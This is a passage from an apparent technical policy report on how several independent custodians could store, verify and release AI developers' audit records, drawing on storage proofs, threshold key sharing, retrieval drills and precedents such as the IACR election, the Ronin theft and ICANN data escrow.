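That assumption matters more as the contractor saves fewer states. For a run of a million steps, Su and colleagues reduce storage from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes by saving a state every 2,000 steps instead of every step. Each saved state ends one interval and begins the next, so losing one makes 4,000 steps impossible to check. If the committee reruns 25 of the 500 intervals, it has only about a 10% chance of drawing one of the two affected and noticing the loss.

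### Testing storage without downloading the file

A custodian could calculate a file's hash, keep it and delete the file, so sending the hash later doesn't prove that it still has the file. The auditor can instead ask for a hash of the file combined with a new secret number, but the custodian would then have to read the whole file for every check. In the example with a petabyte of records, each custodian holds 250 terabytes, which would take nearly three days to read at a gigabyte a second.

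In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues test a random sample of the file instead. In outline, their method has four steps.

1. The depositor divides the file into blocks, uses a secret key to calculate a tag for each block, and sends the blocks and tags to the custodian.
2. An auditor with the key picks some blocks at random, and a random multiplier for each.
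3. The custodian combines the chosen blocks into one number and their tags into another, using the multipliers, and returns both.
4. The auditor uses the key to check that the two numbers fit together.

A simplified version using remainders modulo 17 shows why the custodian needs the blocks. Suppose the key contains the number 5 and lets the auditor calculate a secret mask for each block.

| Block | Mask | Mask + 5 × block | Tag (remainder) |
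|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 23 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 5 |

The auditor sends the multipliers 2 and 7. The custodian combines the blocks, 2 × 4 + 7 × 2 = 22, and returns the remainder, 5. It does the same with the tags, 2 × 6 + 7 × 5 = 47, and returns 13. The auditor combines the masks and adds 5 times the custodian's first number: 2 × 3 + 7 × 12 + 5 × 5 = 115, which also leaves 13. If the custodian had lost the second block and used a zero in its place, its first number would have been 8. The auditor would have got 11, which doesn't match the 13 from the tags.

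In the method Ateniese and colleagues tested, the auditor's question and the server's answer are each slightly more than a kilobit, however large the file is. They checked a 64-megabyte file in about 0.4 seconds with sampling and 1.8 seconds without it.

A developer that held the key could give it to a friendly custodian, which could then invent valid answers. A variant of the method avoids this by letting anyone check the answers without a secret. Another option for seven custodians is for the developer to build a Merkle tree over the blocks of each piece and deposit the root with a witness. A custodian would then answer a check by sending the requested blocks with their inclusion proofs. For 460 blocks of 4 kilobytes from a 250-terabyte piece, the answer would be about 2.4 megabytes. The checker would learn nothing about the records because the custodian stores them only in encrypted form.

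### How many blocks to test

If a share f of the blocks is missing, a random check hits an intact block with probability 1 − f. The probability that c checks find at least one missing block is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^c

If 1% of the blocks are missing, an auditor who makes 460 checks has about a 99% chance of finding a missing block, since the chance that every check lands on a block that is present is 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 0.0098. The number of checks needed depends on the share of blocks that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the file. Small losses take far more checks to find.

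| Share missing | Chance that 460 checks find a missing block | Checks needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically 100% | 44 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 4.5% | 46,050 |

A custodian that deletes data to resell the space has to delete a lot of it, so sampling will detect the loss. A custodian that hides an accident may have lost only a few blocks, which sampling can miss, and even one missing block can ruin an encrypted file.

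Error-correcting codes make small losses harmless. For example, the depositor can add 12 blocks to every group of 128, so that any 128 of the 140 restore the group. Someone who wants to damage the file must then destroy at least 13 blocks in the same group. A custodian that knew which blocks belonged together could delete just 13 from one group, and in a file of 140,000 blocks, 460 checks of random blocks would have only a 4% chance of detecting the loss. The depositor therefore has to hide the grouping by shuffling and encrypting blocks. Ateniese and colleagues simulated attacks on such a file, using 1,137 checks, and found that the chance of damaging it without detection stayed below 1 in 100,000, however many blocks the attacker deleted.

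The records still need this extra protection even though an erasure code spreads each one over the seven custodians. If each custodian lost a random 1% of its 250 terabytes, about 21,000 of the archive's 61 billion sets of seven matching 4-kilobyte blocks would lose four or more blocks, and nobody could restore them.

*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a proof of retrievability, which combines sampling and error correction. The depositor adds an error-correcting code to the file, encrypts the result, appends random blocks called sentinels, and shuffles all the blocks into a secret order. The custodian can't tell a sentinel from a real block. To test the custodian, the depositor asks for the blocks at some of the sentinels' positions and checks that they match. If the custodian has lost a fifth of the file, each sentinel has a one-in-five chance of being missing, so checking 21 of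 them reveals the loss with 99% probability. The code and the sentinels typically make the file about 15% larger.

Each sentinel can be used in only one test, because the custodian could keep the ones it has already shown and delete the rest of the data. Monthly tests with 460 sentinels each would use 55,200 sentinels over ten years. Tags and Merkle trees have no such limit, so they are better for long retention periods.

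### Repairing what a check finds

Checks protect a record only if someone repairs the losses they reveal. Suppose each of the seven custodians has a 5% chance each year of losing its piece, independently of the others. If nobody checks for ten years, the chance of losing at least four pieces, and therefore the record, is 29%. If the custodians check and repair every year, the ten-year chance of losing the record falls to about 0.2%.

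Since the early 2000s, libraries have automatically checked and repaired their copies of electronic journals with LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system that began at Stanford University. Each library keeps its own complete copy, and its computer regularly polls a random sample of other libraries' computers to check that the copy is correct. Each polled computer hashes its own copy together with a new random number, so that it can't reuse an old answer. If nearly all the results match the first library's copy, that library's computer does nothing. If nearly all differ, it fetches a repair from one of the other libraries. If the results are split, it alerts a person, since a split may mean that someone is attacking the system.

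*Preserving Peer Replicas by Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (Maniatis et al., 2003) describes a protocol that limits how often libraries vote, so that an attacker can't speed up an attack by using more computers. In simulations, even some very powerful attackers who persisted for many years had only a small chance of causing irreparable damage before the system detected them. Simulated attackers follow the strategies that researchers think of, so this is weaker evidence than years of real attacks would be.

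The seven custodians could not copy LOCKSS exactly, because its libraries hold identical, readable copies, while each custodian holds a different encrypted piece and cannot check it against the others. A custodian would compare its piece with the hash that a witness holds, and four other custodians would have to help rebuild a damaged piece. LOCKSS's alarm would still be worth copying, because if three custodians report losses in the same month, one more loss could destroy the records. A person should find out whether the three losses have a common cause.

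### What a custodian's signature shows

A custodian can pass every storage test and still refuse to hand over the record. Juels and Kaliski's proof shows only that the custodian could return the file. They acknowledge this limit and point out that a dishonest custodian can tell a retrieval from a test, because retrieving a file takes many more requests.

Blockchain developers have worked on a similar problem. Many blockchain users download only a short header for each block of transactions, and a dishonest group could publish the header but withhold the transactions. Some systems therefore appoint a data availability committee, whose members sign a certificate that the data is available. In an example from *Understanding Data Availability Sampling*, users accept a certificate if eight of the ten committee members have signed it, and they can rely on it if eight members are honest.

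The meaning of a signature depends on what the member checked before signing. *Dimensions of design space for data availability*, from the blockchain company Espresso, describes the company's design, in which each member receives one piece of the data, compares it with a published commitment, and signs. The signature shows that the member claims to have received a valid piece on that day, but not that the member kept it or would give it to anyone.

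Any four custodians can restore a record, so a deposit with such receipts from five of the seven can survive the failure of one signer, and a deposit with receipts from all seven can survive three failures. The developer should have to keep trying until all seven have signed.

*Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018) describes how users can test availability by requesting random chunks of the data. *Information Dispersal with Provable Retrievability for Rollups* (2021) explains that the block's producer doubles the data with an erasure code, so that any half of the chunks restores the whole. To hide even one transaction, the producer must withhold more than half of the chunks, so a random request would fail more than half the time. *Primer on data availability checks* (2019) calculates that the chance of 100 such requests all succeeding is about 1 in 10³⁰.

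Sampling works less well when whoever holds the data answers selectively. A reply to Espresso's post describes an attack in which storage nodes answer one user's requests and ignore everyone else's, so that only this user believes the data is available. Systems could prevent the attack by hiding who is asking, but according to the reply, none did at the time. Audit custodians will usually know who is asking, because they have to check the auditor's authority.

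The developer can also encode the data wrongly. In the seven-custodian arrangement, it could send out pieces that don't belong to the same file, so that custodians 1 to 4 would restore one transcript and custodians 4 to 7 another. Each piece would match its own hash and pass every storage test. To detect the fault, someone has to rebuild the file, calculate all seven pieces from it and compare their hashes with the witnessed ones.

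### When a custodian denies having refused

Suppose an auditor complains that custodian 3 ignored a request, and custodian 3 produces the piece as soon as an arbiter asks for it. The custodian may have refused the auditor and then changed its mind, the auditor may have invented the complaint, or the network may have lost the message. *Primer on data availability checks* concludes that the arbiter can't fairly punish either side, because the evidence looks the same in each case. But if nobody is punished, a custodian can delay every audit, and an auditor can harass custodians with false complaints.

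Espresso notes that complaints from many independent people are more convincing than a complaint from one. A confidential audit may have only one auditor, so it is better to make both the request and the reply visible to others. The auditor posts the request in the custodians' shared log, which records the date. Each custodian then has a fixed time, perhaps five working days, to encrypt its partial decryptions for the auditor and post them in the log, and to upload its pieces to a server that the other custodians can see. Even if 40 transcripts took up 40 megabytes each, a custodian would have to upload only 400 megabytes.

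With this procedure, the arbiter only has to check whether custodian 3's reply arrived by the deadline, and no longer has to decide whether it refused. A late reply may still have an innocent cause, such as a power cut, so the rules should allow extensions requested before the deadline. They should also treat repeated lateness as a breach, whatever the cause.

A custodian could meet the deadline by posting invalid data. Anyone can compare an uploaded piece with its witnessed hash, but only the auditor can read the encrypted partial decryptions, so the auditor should use a new encryption key for each request. If a reply is invalid, the auditor can give the arbiter that key as proof. This would reveal one custodian's partial decryptions, which can't open a record without those of three others.

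*State of the art of Data Availability* describes two safeguards for blockchains. In a proof of custody, members include a value tied to the data when they sign, and lose money if that value is wrong. This discourages them from signing for data they never downloaded. In an interactive dispute, other participants can force a member to publish the data on the blockchain. Custodians could safely publish encrypted pieces in such a dispute, but they should never publish their key shares.

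### Records that open but no longer work

Ku and Siddiqui point out that a preserved transcript can't show how a model that is no longer available would have answered an untested prompt.

In one sample of 22 retired models, 17 had been available for less than two years, and the longest any had been available was a little over three. The EU's AI Act requires documentation for high-risk systems to be kept for ten years. A model's retirement date can also differ between platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 from its own services on 19 February 2026, while Google Cloud scheduled a later shutdown. Anthropic says it preserves the weights of retired models, so it could still run one for an auditor.

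Auditors can't rely on a model's recommended replacement to reproduce its decisions. In addition to the pair of models that differed in 19 of 50 cases, Ku and Siddiqui compared Llama 3.1 8B with its recommended successor, GPT-OSS 20B, and found that 32 of 50 decisions changed. They treat this result with caution because the older model had approved 49 of the 50 requests, so any stricter model would have reversed many of its decisions.

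Even the original model may not produce exactly the same text twice. Siddiqui gave each model each case three times, with the randomness setting at zero. Across 100 combinations of model and case in the Llama family, the decision varied in 2, but the wording of the reasons varied in 40. For the GPT-OSS models, the figures were 2 and 24. An auditor who expected the same text word for word would often wrongly conclude that the model or the record had changed.

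The developer should repeat some tests while the model is still available and deposit all the answers, so that auditors know how much variation is normal. A few repetitions are not enough. Ku and Siddiqui calculate that even after 30 identical answers, the true rate of deviation could be as high as 11%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Bringing that limit below 2.4% takes 157 identical answers, and even this assumes that the answers are independent.

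Rerunning an evaluation also requires the scorer, the software and suitable hardware.

| What is missing | What an auditor can still do | What the developer should have deposited |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Read the transcripts, but not ask new questions | The weights of the tested version and its settings |
| The scorer | Score the transcripts by hand | The scoring code; if another AI model did the scoring, that model's weights and its original judgements |
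| The software | Try to rebuild it from a list of versions | A complete image of the system that ran the test |
| The hardware | Rerun the test on other processors and allow for small differences | The type of processor, and results from several types |

Su and colleagues' tests of OVIG offer some evidence that auditors can allow for hardware differences when they replay training. They measured how much honest runs normally differ on ten types of processor, including one from AMD. In a test with three of these types, they applied limits measured on some processors to replays on others, and OVIG rejected no honest run. It also detected every kind of cheating they tried. However, someone has to measure these limits in advance for each kind of training. The largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters, and they trained only part of it.

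### A retrieval drill

The custodians could hold a drill every three months in which they open some records as if for a real audit. This would show whether the custodians will cooperate, whether their key shares still work and whether the evaluation will still run, which storage tests don't reveal.

1. After the developer has made its deposits, a public random draw selects 60 records from the witnessed log.
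2. An accredited auditor requests the records under the normal release rule. The developer can object, and the usual deadlines apply.
3. All seven custodians reply through the shared log, even though four would be enough, because the drill has to test every key share.
4. The auditor rebuilds each file from four pieces, calculates the other three and compares them with what the remaining custodians sent.
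5. The auditor decrypts the file with one group of four custodians and then with another that includes the remaining three. The auditor compares the result with the commitment, and reads enough of it to confirm that it is the promised transcript and not a file of zeros.
6. The auditor reruns one evaluation using only the deposited model, scorer and software, without help from the developer, and compares the score with the original.
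7. The auditor publishes the results, including the failures.

If all 60 records open, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of the archive is unreadable. Four successful drills in a year would lower that limit to about 1.2%, provided the archive did not deteriorate between them. A single rerun is much weaker evidence about the other evaluations, so each drill should rerun a different kind of test, and some should use the oldest model in the archive.

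A custodian could cooperate with every drill and then obstruct a real audit, just as it could pass a storage test and then refuse to release the file. A drill request should therefore look like a routine inspection, and the custodians should learn only afterwards that it was a drill.

Drills should not expose users' conversations unnecessarily. The developer could let an independent party add invented conversations to the telemetry, encrypted like the real ones, and the drill could open only those. As with sentinels, the custodians could not tell which conversations were invented. Such a drill would test whether the custodians could open telemetry, but not whether the developer had deposited the real conversations correctly.

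The published results should give the median and longest time from the request to a readable record, the number of custodians that missed the deadline, and the number of records that failed at each step. They should also say whether the evaluation ran and how far its score differed from the original. If a drill finds that three custodians have lost their key shares, the auditor should publish the number immediately but withhold the names until the others have issued new shares. Otherwise, an attacker who wanted to destroy the records would know which four custodians still had working shares and would need to disable only one of them.

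## What has to be true of the custodians

Shared custody needs custodians who respond to auditors' requests and do not collude. A successful drill shows that enough of them will respond, but not whether four of them are also reading the records in private. NIST describes threshold schemes in general as a trade-off between security properties such as secrecy and availability.

### Why the threshold is four

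Suppose that up to b of the n custodians are faulty, meaning that they may leak their shares or refuse to respond, whichever does more harm. The records stay secret only if the faulty custodians hold fewer than t shares between them, so t must be at least b + 1. An auditor can open the records only if the other n − b custodians are enough, so t can be at most n − b. Together, the limits are

b + 1 ≤ t ≤ n − b

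A threshold can satisfy both limits only if n is at least 2b + 1. A committee that has to withstand three faulty custodians needs at least seven members, and with seven, the threshold must be four. An eighth member would allow a threshold of four or five, but the committee would need nine to withstand four faulty custodians.

A developer may fear leaks more than refusals, or the reverse. For a committee of n custodians to withstand x leaks and y refusals, the threshold t must be at least x + 1 and at most n − y. For instance, a threshold of six out of seven withstands five leaks but only one refusal.

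The limits hold only if an auditor can recognise a wrong answer and ignore it. The custodians' proofs make this possible, so a custodian that sends a false partial decryption does no more harm than one that sends nothing. Without the proofs, the auditor would have to find the key that fits most of the answers, and would need t + 2b answers to correct b false ones. Since t is at least b + 1, n would have to be at least 3b + 1, so seven custodians could tolerate only two faulty ones.

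### How often a committee fails

If each custodian is unavailable with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least k of n are unavailable at once is the sum of

C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

for every j from k to n. With a threshold of four, seven custodians fail to open a record when at least four are unavailable. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, the chance that exactly four are is 35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³, or 0.0188%. Adding the chances for five, six and seven brings the total to 0.0194%. If all seven had to respond, the chance of failure would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%.

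The same formula applies to leaks, except that it takes t leaked shares to open the records. The table assumes that each custodian also has a 5% chance of leaking its share between renewals.

| Threshold, out of seven | Enough custodians leak to open the records | Too few are available for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.00001% |
| 3 | 0.38% | 0.0006% |
| 4 | 0.019% | 0.019% |
| 5 | 0.0006% | 0.38% |
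| 6 | 0.00001% | 4.4% |
| 7 | Less than 0.0000001% | 30% |

If a power cut makes a custodian unavailable, the auditor can try again the next day, but nobody can undo a leak. It is more serious if a custodian loses its share permanently, especially when every share is needed.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its 2025 election because one of its three trustees irretrievably lost a private key. Members were electing three directors and four officers (IACR, 2025) using Helios, an electronic voting system that encrypts the votes. Each trustee held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and the association required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the announcement, in which the association called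 the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that recovering the result was technically impossible.

The election failed because it required all three trustees to keep their keys through the month of voting, from 17 October to 16 November, and one of them did not. Nobody had attacked the system, and the votes stayed secret. Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that the association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates. The trustee had resigned, so the association appointed a replacement. It also lowered the threshold from three keys to two and introduced clearer written procedures for handling keys.

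If each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key, the new threshold lowers the chance of losing the result from 14% to 0.7%. But it also lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent, as a reader pointed out in the comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Another reader suggested requiring three of five trustees. That would have kept the protection against two colluding trustees, allowed for two lost keys, and lowered the chance of losing the result to about 0.1%, but the association would have had to find two more trustees.

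The IACR could hold its election again. If custodians lose the key to the logs of a 2028 deployment incident, the AI developer can't repeat the incident, so audit committees need more spare key shares than the IACR election had.

### When several custodians depend on the same thing

Those probabilities are too optimistic if custodians can fail for the same reason. Suppose four of the seven rent servers from one cloud provider, which is down 2% of the time, and each custodian is also unavailable 5% of the time for reasons of its own. When the provider is down, only three custodians can respond, so every request fails. When it is up, the earlier calculation applies:

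0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000194 = 0.0202

The chance of failure rises from 0.019% to 2.02%, about a hundredfold. It depends heavily on how many custodians use the same provider.

| Custodians using one provider | Chance that a request fails |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019% |
| 2 | 0.064% |
| 3 | 0.39% |
| 4 | 2.02% |

At most three custodians should therefore share any one provider, and two would be better. The same limit should apply to other shared dependencies, such as release software, a contractor with administrator access, or a government that can compel disclosure.

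Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for how many independent auditors a group of similar auditors is worth, which works equally well for custodians. Let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two custodians, which is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if the custodians always fail together. The share of the committee that fails at any moment then has a variance of

p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

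For m independent custodians, the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Seven custodians with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to 4.4 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to 1.75. Adding custodians can't raise the effective number above one divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a hundred custodians are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

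The formula assumes that all custodians are equally likely to fail and that every pair has the same correlation. Neither is true in the cloud example. The four custodians that share a provider have a correlation of about 0.28 with each other and none with the other three. One outage at that provider stops every audit, even though applying the formula to the average correlation across all 21 pairs gives an effective number between four and five, above the threshold of four. The formula is a useful warning against counting similar custodians as independent, but it can't replace a list of what each custodian depends on.

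Reliability engineers often use another model, in which a fixed share of each component's failures, called the beta factor, comes from a cause that disables all the components at once. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an industrial safety standard in which the expected range is roughly 0.5% to 5% for electronic equipment of deliberately different designs. If the beta factor were 5% for the seven custodians, and each were unavailable 5% of the time, a shared cause would disable all of them 0.25% of the time. The committee would then fail about 0.27% of the time, 14 times as often as with independent failures. Expanding it to 21 custodians with a threshold of 11 would lower this only to 0.25%, because additional custodians don't help against a cause that affects all of them.

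Custodians can also fail in related ways without sharing anything an inspector could list. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Seven custodians that each write their own release software could likewise all misread the same ambiguous sentence in the specification.

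A failed electronic vote in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt in 2026 may be an example of a shared dependency. Officials needed two digital keys to open the ballot box and had saved each on three USB sticks, according to Swissinfo's *Que pensent les spécialistes du mystère de l'urne de vote électronique verrouillée*. The copies protected against the loss of a stick, but reading any of them required a further code, which had worked before the vote and then stopped working. This made one of the keys unavailable and left more than 2,000 votes from Swiss citizens abroad uncounted. Prosecutors were still investigating the cause.

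Physical custody can have the same problem. The internet's domain name system uses digital signatures to prove that address information is genuine, and these signatures depend on a root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, keeps this key in tamper-resistant devices at two American sites. About every three months, it holds a filmed ceremony at which the root key signs the working keys for the coming period. Each site has seven outside volunteers called crypto officers, and at least three must attend to unlock a device. Each device holds the whole key, so requiring three officers restricts access to the device but doesn't split the key.

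In February 2020, enough officers had come to the ceremony in California, but a lock on a safe failed. ICANN had the safe drilled open and held the ceremony several days late. The threshold had worked as intended, but everyone depended on the lock. The delay did no damage because ICANN prepares signatures well before it needs them. An audit committee could allow for similar delays by setting deadlines well before the records expire.

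Two months later, the officers could not travel because of the pandemic, so they sent the keys to their deposit boxes to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that the officers would not have to travel again soon. This kept the system running, but for a time the staff held keys that the officers were supposed to keep from them. Custodians should agree in advance on such emergency arrangements and when they end, because improvised ones can outlast the emergency.

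### Many keys under one organisation's control

A leftover emergency arrangement contributed to one of the largest cryptocurrency thefts. The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity, and a service called a bridge lets users move assets between Ronin and Ethereum. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, the computers that approve transactions. In March 2022, an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar.

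Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, so the attacker gained four keys by breaking into one company. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains how the attacker got the fifth signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, so the Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game, let the company sign certain transactions on its behalf. They ended the arrangement in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used Sky Mavis's systems to obtain the Axie DAO's signature.

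Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) reports that the attack had started with a phishing message to one Sky Mavis employee. A thief was supposed to need five of the nine keys, but access to a single company's network was enough.

Sky Mavis immediately raised the threshold to eight of nine. It had chosen five partly for availability, because some validators were slow to catch up with the blockchain. With eight required, any two absences block a withdrawal. If each validator were independently unavailable 5% of the time, withdrawals would be blocked about 7% of the time. That may be acceptable for a few months after a theft, but it would be a poor permanent rule for audits. The company also replaced its own validators, and by its post-mortem it had increased the total to 11 and was aiming for 21 within three months.

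Who controlled the validators mattered more than how many there were, although Sky Mavis called the small number the root cause in an update two days after announcing the theft. If Sky Mavis had controlled 11 of 21 validators and the threshold had been 11, the same break-in would still have been enough. A committee should count how many organisations an attacker would have to compromise, allowing for standing permissions, rather than how many keys.

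Multichain, another service for moving assets between blockchains, had even less separation. It used multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly sign a transaction without assembling the key. Multichain reportedly promised in its terms that the computers were "incapable of one-person control". On 7 July 2023, someone moved assets worth more than $127 million out of the service.

A customer, the Fantom Foundation, sued in Singapore and argued that the theft was possible because Multichain's chief executive had ultimate control of the assets. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another*, the judge, Mohamed Faizal (2024), recorded that Multichain had publicly admitted this. But Multichain did not take part in the case, so his account relies mainly on Fantom's claims, and he made no finding on whether its accusations were true.

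According to Blockworks' *Multichain*, the company said that its computers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account and that Chinese police had detained him on 21 May. The Block reports that the people who normally signed transactions then lost their access, so the team could not at first fix technical problems. Relying on one person's account therefore threatened both secrecy and availability, even though the cryptography may have worked as designed.

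Multichain shut down without fixing the arrangement. Mikko Ohtamaa, an independent security researcher, told DL News that outsiders could easily have found out that the service relied on a single cloud account or legal entity. Auditors checking whether seven custodians are really separate should ask who owns each hosting account, who can reset its passwords and who can install software on it. A storage test or retrieval drill would not reveal shared control, because one person with all seven shares can answer every request on time.

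### Reading records without leaving a trace

The Ronin theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. The theft of a record is harder to notice because the original stays in place. If four custodians secretly combine what they hold, the encrypted pieces do not change, every commitment still matches, and the shared log has no entry for what they did.

The recovered key doesn't reveal who recovered it either. In the earlier example with a threshold of three, custodians 1, 2 and 3 calculated the same key, 13, as custodians 3, 4 and 5. Someone who later found that key in a criminal's possession could not tell which group had sold it.

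drand, a public randomness service, has the same weakness. A group of organisations including Cloudflare and the Swiss university EPFL launched it in 2019, and it publishes a new random number every few seconds. Each member uses its key share to sign the number of the current round, and the answers of more than half the members combine into a signature from which anyone can calculate the random number. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the members can't choose a result that suits them. They can admit new organisations by redistributing the shares, which leaves the public key unchanged.

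Anyone can check whether drand is available, because the numbers stop if too many members are absent. But users have to trust the members to keep future numbers secret. A majority of members could calculate next month's numbers today, and the numbers would look completely normal when they appeared. That would matter to an auditor who used drand to choose which training steps to replay. No public evidence suggests that drand's members have calculated numbers early, but a successful conspiracy wouldn't leave any such evidence.

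Custodians can make secret reading harder by each keeping their key share in a tamper-resistant device that signs a running count of its uses. If a device had calculated 45 partial decryptions but the shared log listed only 40, an inspector would know that something was wrong. This works only if no copy of the share exists outside the device, so the committee would have to create the key inside such devices.

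An independent party could also plant bait among the deposits, such as an invented transcript containing a password for a monitored account. If anyone tried the password, the committee would know that someone had read the transcript, but not who. The developer must not keep a copy of the bait, or the developer would be a suspect too.

### Tracing a share that someone has sold

A custodian might well sell its share if it expected never to be caught. In 2021, Vipul Goyal, Yifan Song and Akshayaram Srinivasan considered a buyer who offers custodians money for their shares and collects them without leaving evidence. They introduced traceable secret sharing, which lets an investigator trace leaked shares to the custodians that sold them and prove the sale in court.

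Their construction needed very large shares. Dan Boneh, Aditi Partap and Lior Rotem published more practical versions in 2024, in which a share is only twice as long as the secret. One is based on Shamir's scheme, where a share is a polynomial's value at a certain position. In this version, each custodian receives a secret random position instead of a public one such as 1, 2 or 3.

This example shows how positions can identify the sellers. Suppose any three custodians can restore the key, and the custodians at positions 3 and 5 sell a program containing their two shares. The buyer enters a third share, obtained elsewhere, and the program returns the key. An investigator who obtains the program can enter invented shares and measure how much the answer changes when the share's value rises from 0 to 1. Calculations are again modulo 17.

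| Position entered | Answer for value 0 | Answer for value 1 | Change | Reciprocal of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The reciprocal is the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the change, as 4 × 13 = 52 does. At position 0, it must be 1, because the polynomial's value there is the key itself. Only one quadratic passes through the values 1, 13 and 7 at positions 0, 1 and 2:

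q(x) = 1 + 4x + 8x²

It equals 0 at the sellers' positions, x = 3 and x = 5, since q(3) = 85 and q(5) = 221 are both multiples of 17. The method works because the program has to multiply the third share by 3 × 5 / ((3 − x)(5 − x)), and the reciprocal of that expression is zero exactly when x equals a seller's position. With numbers as large as those used in practice, an investigator could not plausibly find a custodian's secret position by chance.

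Tracing in this way requires the investigator to obtain a working program, perhaps by posing as a buyer, and query it repeatedly. Someone must also have recorded which custodian received which position. That person could use the record to frame an innocent custodian, so Goyal, Song and Srinivasan require evidence that even a dishonest dealer can't fabricate. A committee that creates its own key has no dealer, so it would have to adapt the scheme.

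The most important condition is that the custodians willing to sell their shares number fewer than the threshold for restoring the key. If four of the seven cooperate, they can restore the key and sell the key itself, with nothing in it to identify them. In a separate 2024 paper, Boneh, Partap and Rotem address this case for threshold decryption, where custodians use their shares without assembling a key. They design the encryption so that if a group large enough to decrypt sells a decryption program, an investigator can test the program and identify at least some of the group. They describe several constructions and say that much work remains.

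Even this method works only if the investigator has a program to test. If four custodians decrypt a transcript and send a buyer only the text, or describe it to a rival over the phone, there is no program to query. Traceable schemes make selling access riskier, particularly to strangers, but a committee that wants to prevent private reading still has to choose custodians that are unlikely to collude.

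## Appointing, paying and compelling the custodians

Whether custodians collude or give in to pressure depends largely on who appoints them, who pays them and who can punish them. Two other industries have had to settle these questions. Companies that run internet domains deposit a copy of their data every day with an escrow agent, a firm that holds material for others. American stockbrokers had to give an outsider access to their electronic records until regulators relaxed the rule in 2022.

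### Daily deposits by domain registries

A registry runs a top-level domain such as .org and keeps the list of who holds each name in it. If a registry failed and its list disappeared, it would be hard to tell who held those names, so ICANN makes registries keep a copy elsewhere. ICANN's July 2026 agreement for the .web domain requires the American company Verisign to hire an independent escrow agent (ICANN, 2026). Verisign must deposit a full copy every Sunday and at least the latest changes on each of the other six days. It encrypts each deposit with the agent's public key and signs it with its own private key.

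Verisign hires the agent, but their contract must name ICANN as a beneficiary, which lets ICANN enforce it. A regulator or accreditation body would need the same right to enforce an AI developer's contracts with its custodians. Otherwise only the developer could sue a custodian for refusing an audit, and the developer might not want the audit to happen.

ICANN's (2017) template contract with the German agent DENIC requires the agent to release the data to ICANN after certain events or on a court's order. ICANN (2013) had used the same wording with another agent, NCC. These terms leave the agent little to judge. In a sample agreement on Law Insider, a library of contract clauses, ICANN confirms that it has notified the registry of the termination, demands the data, and promises to use it only as the registry agreement permits. The agent also receives a cheque for $100.

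Each agent is a single custodian, however. ICANN (2007) reports that the agent decrypted every deposit to check its format, completeness and origin, then destroyed the readable version. An agent that keeps the encrypted file and its own private key can decrypt the file again at any time.

ICANN also has two advantages that AI auditors lack. A registry needs a contract with ICANN to run its domain, so it can't easily refuse to make deposits. Missing entries are fairly easy to notice too, because the names are in use on the public internet. An AI developer can train a model without any such contract, and a missing transcript may leave no trace elsewhere.

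### Rule 17a-4 and its 2022 change

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells stockbrokers how to keep their records. Before the SEC amended the rule, a broker that kept some records only in electronic form needed at least one third party that could access its storage and download them (Federal Register, 2022). The third party filed a signed promise to supply the records promptly to regulators. According to Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*, this was in case the firm failed or was unable to supply them itself.

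The third party had access to the broker's storage but did not have to keep a copy, so it could not recover a file the broker had already deleted.

Since 3 January 2023, a broker has been able to name one of its own executives instead. The executive must make similar promises and can appoint up to three specialists to help, according to the SEC. Gary Gensler, then SEC chair, said the new requirements might reduce some firms' compliance costs, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2022) reports. The SEC also abolished an option to place the file formats and source code needed to read the records in escrow, after receiving no comments on the proposal to do so.

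The change saves money and spares brokers from giving an outsider a standing login to all their files. But it works least well in the situation the old rule was meant for. The SEC says its staff might have to operate a broker's system if, for example, the firm has failed and no longer has enough employees to answer requests. By then, the designated executive may have left too.

The SEC can tolerate this risk better than an AI auditor could. It licenses brokers, inspects them and can fine them. Most trades also appear in the records of an exchange, a clearing house or the other party, unlike an AI developer's internal tests. An AI regime that copied the 2022 version would leave the developer as the single custodian, with one named employee held responsible.

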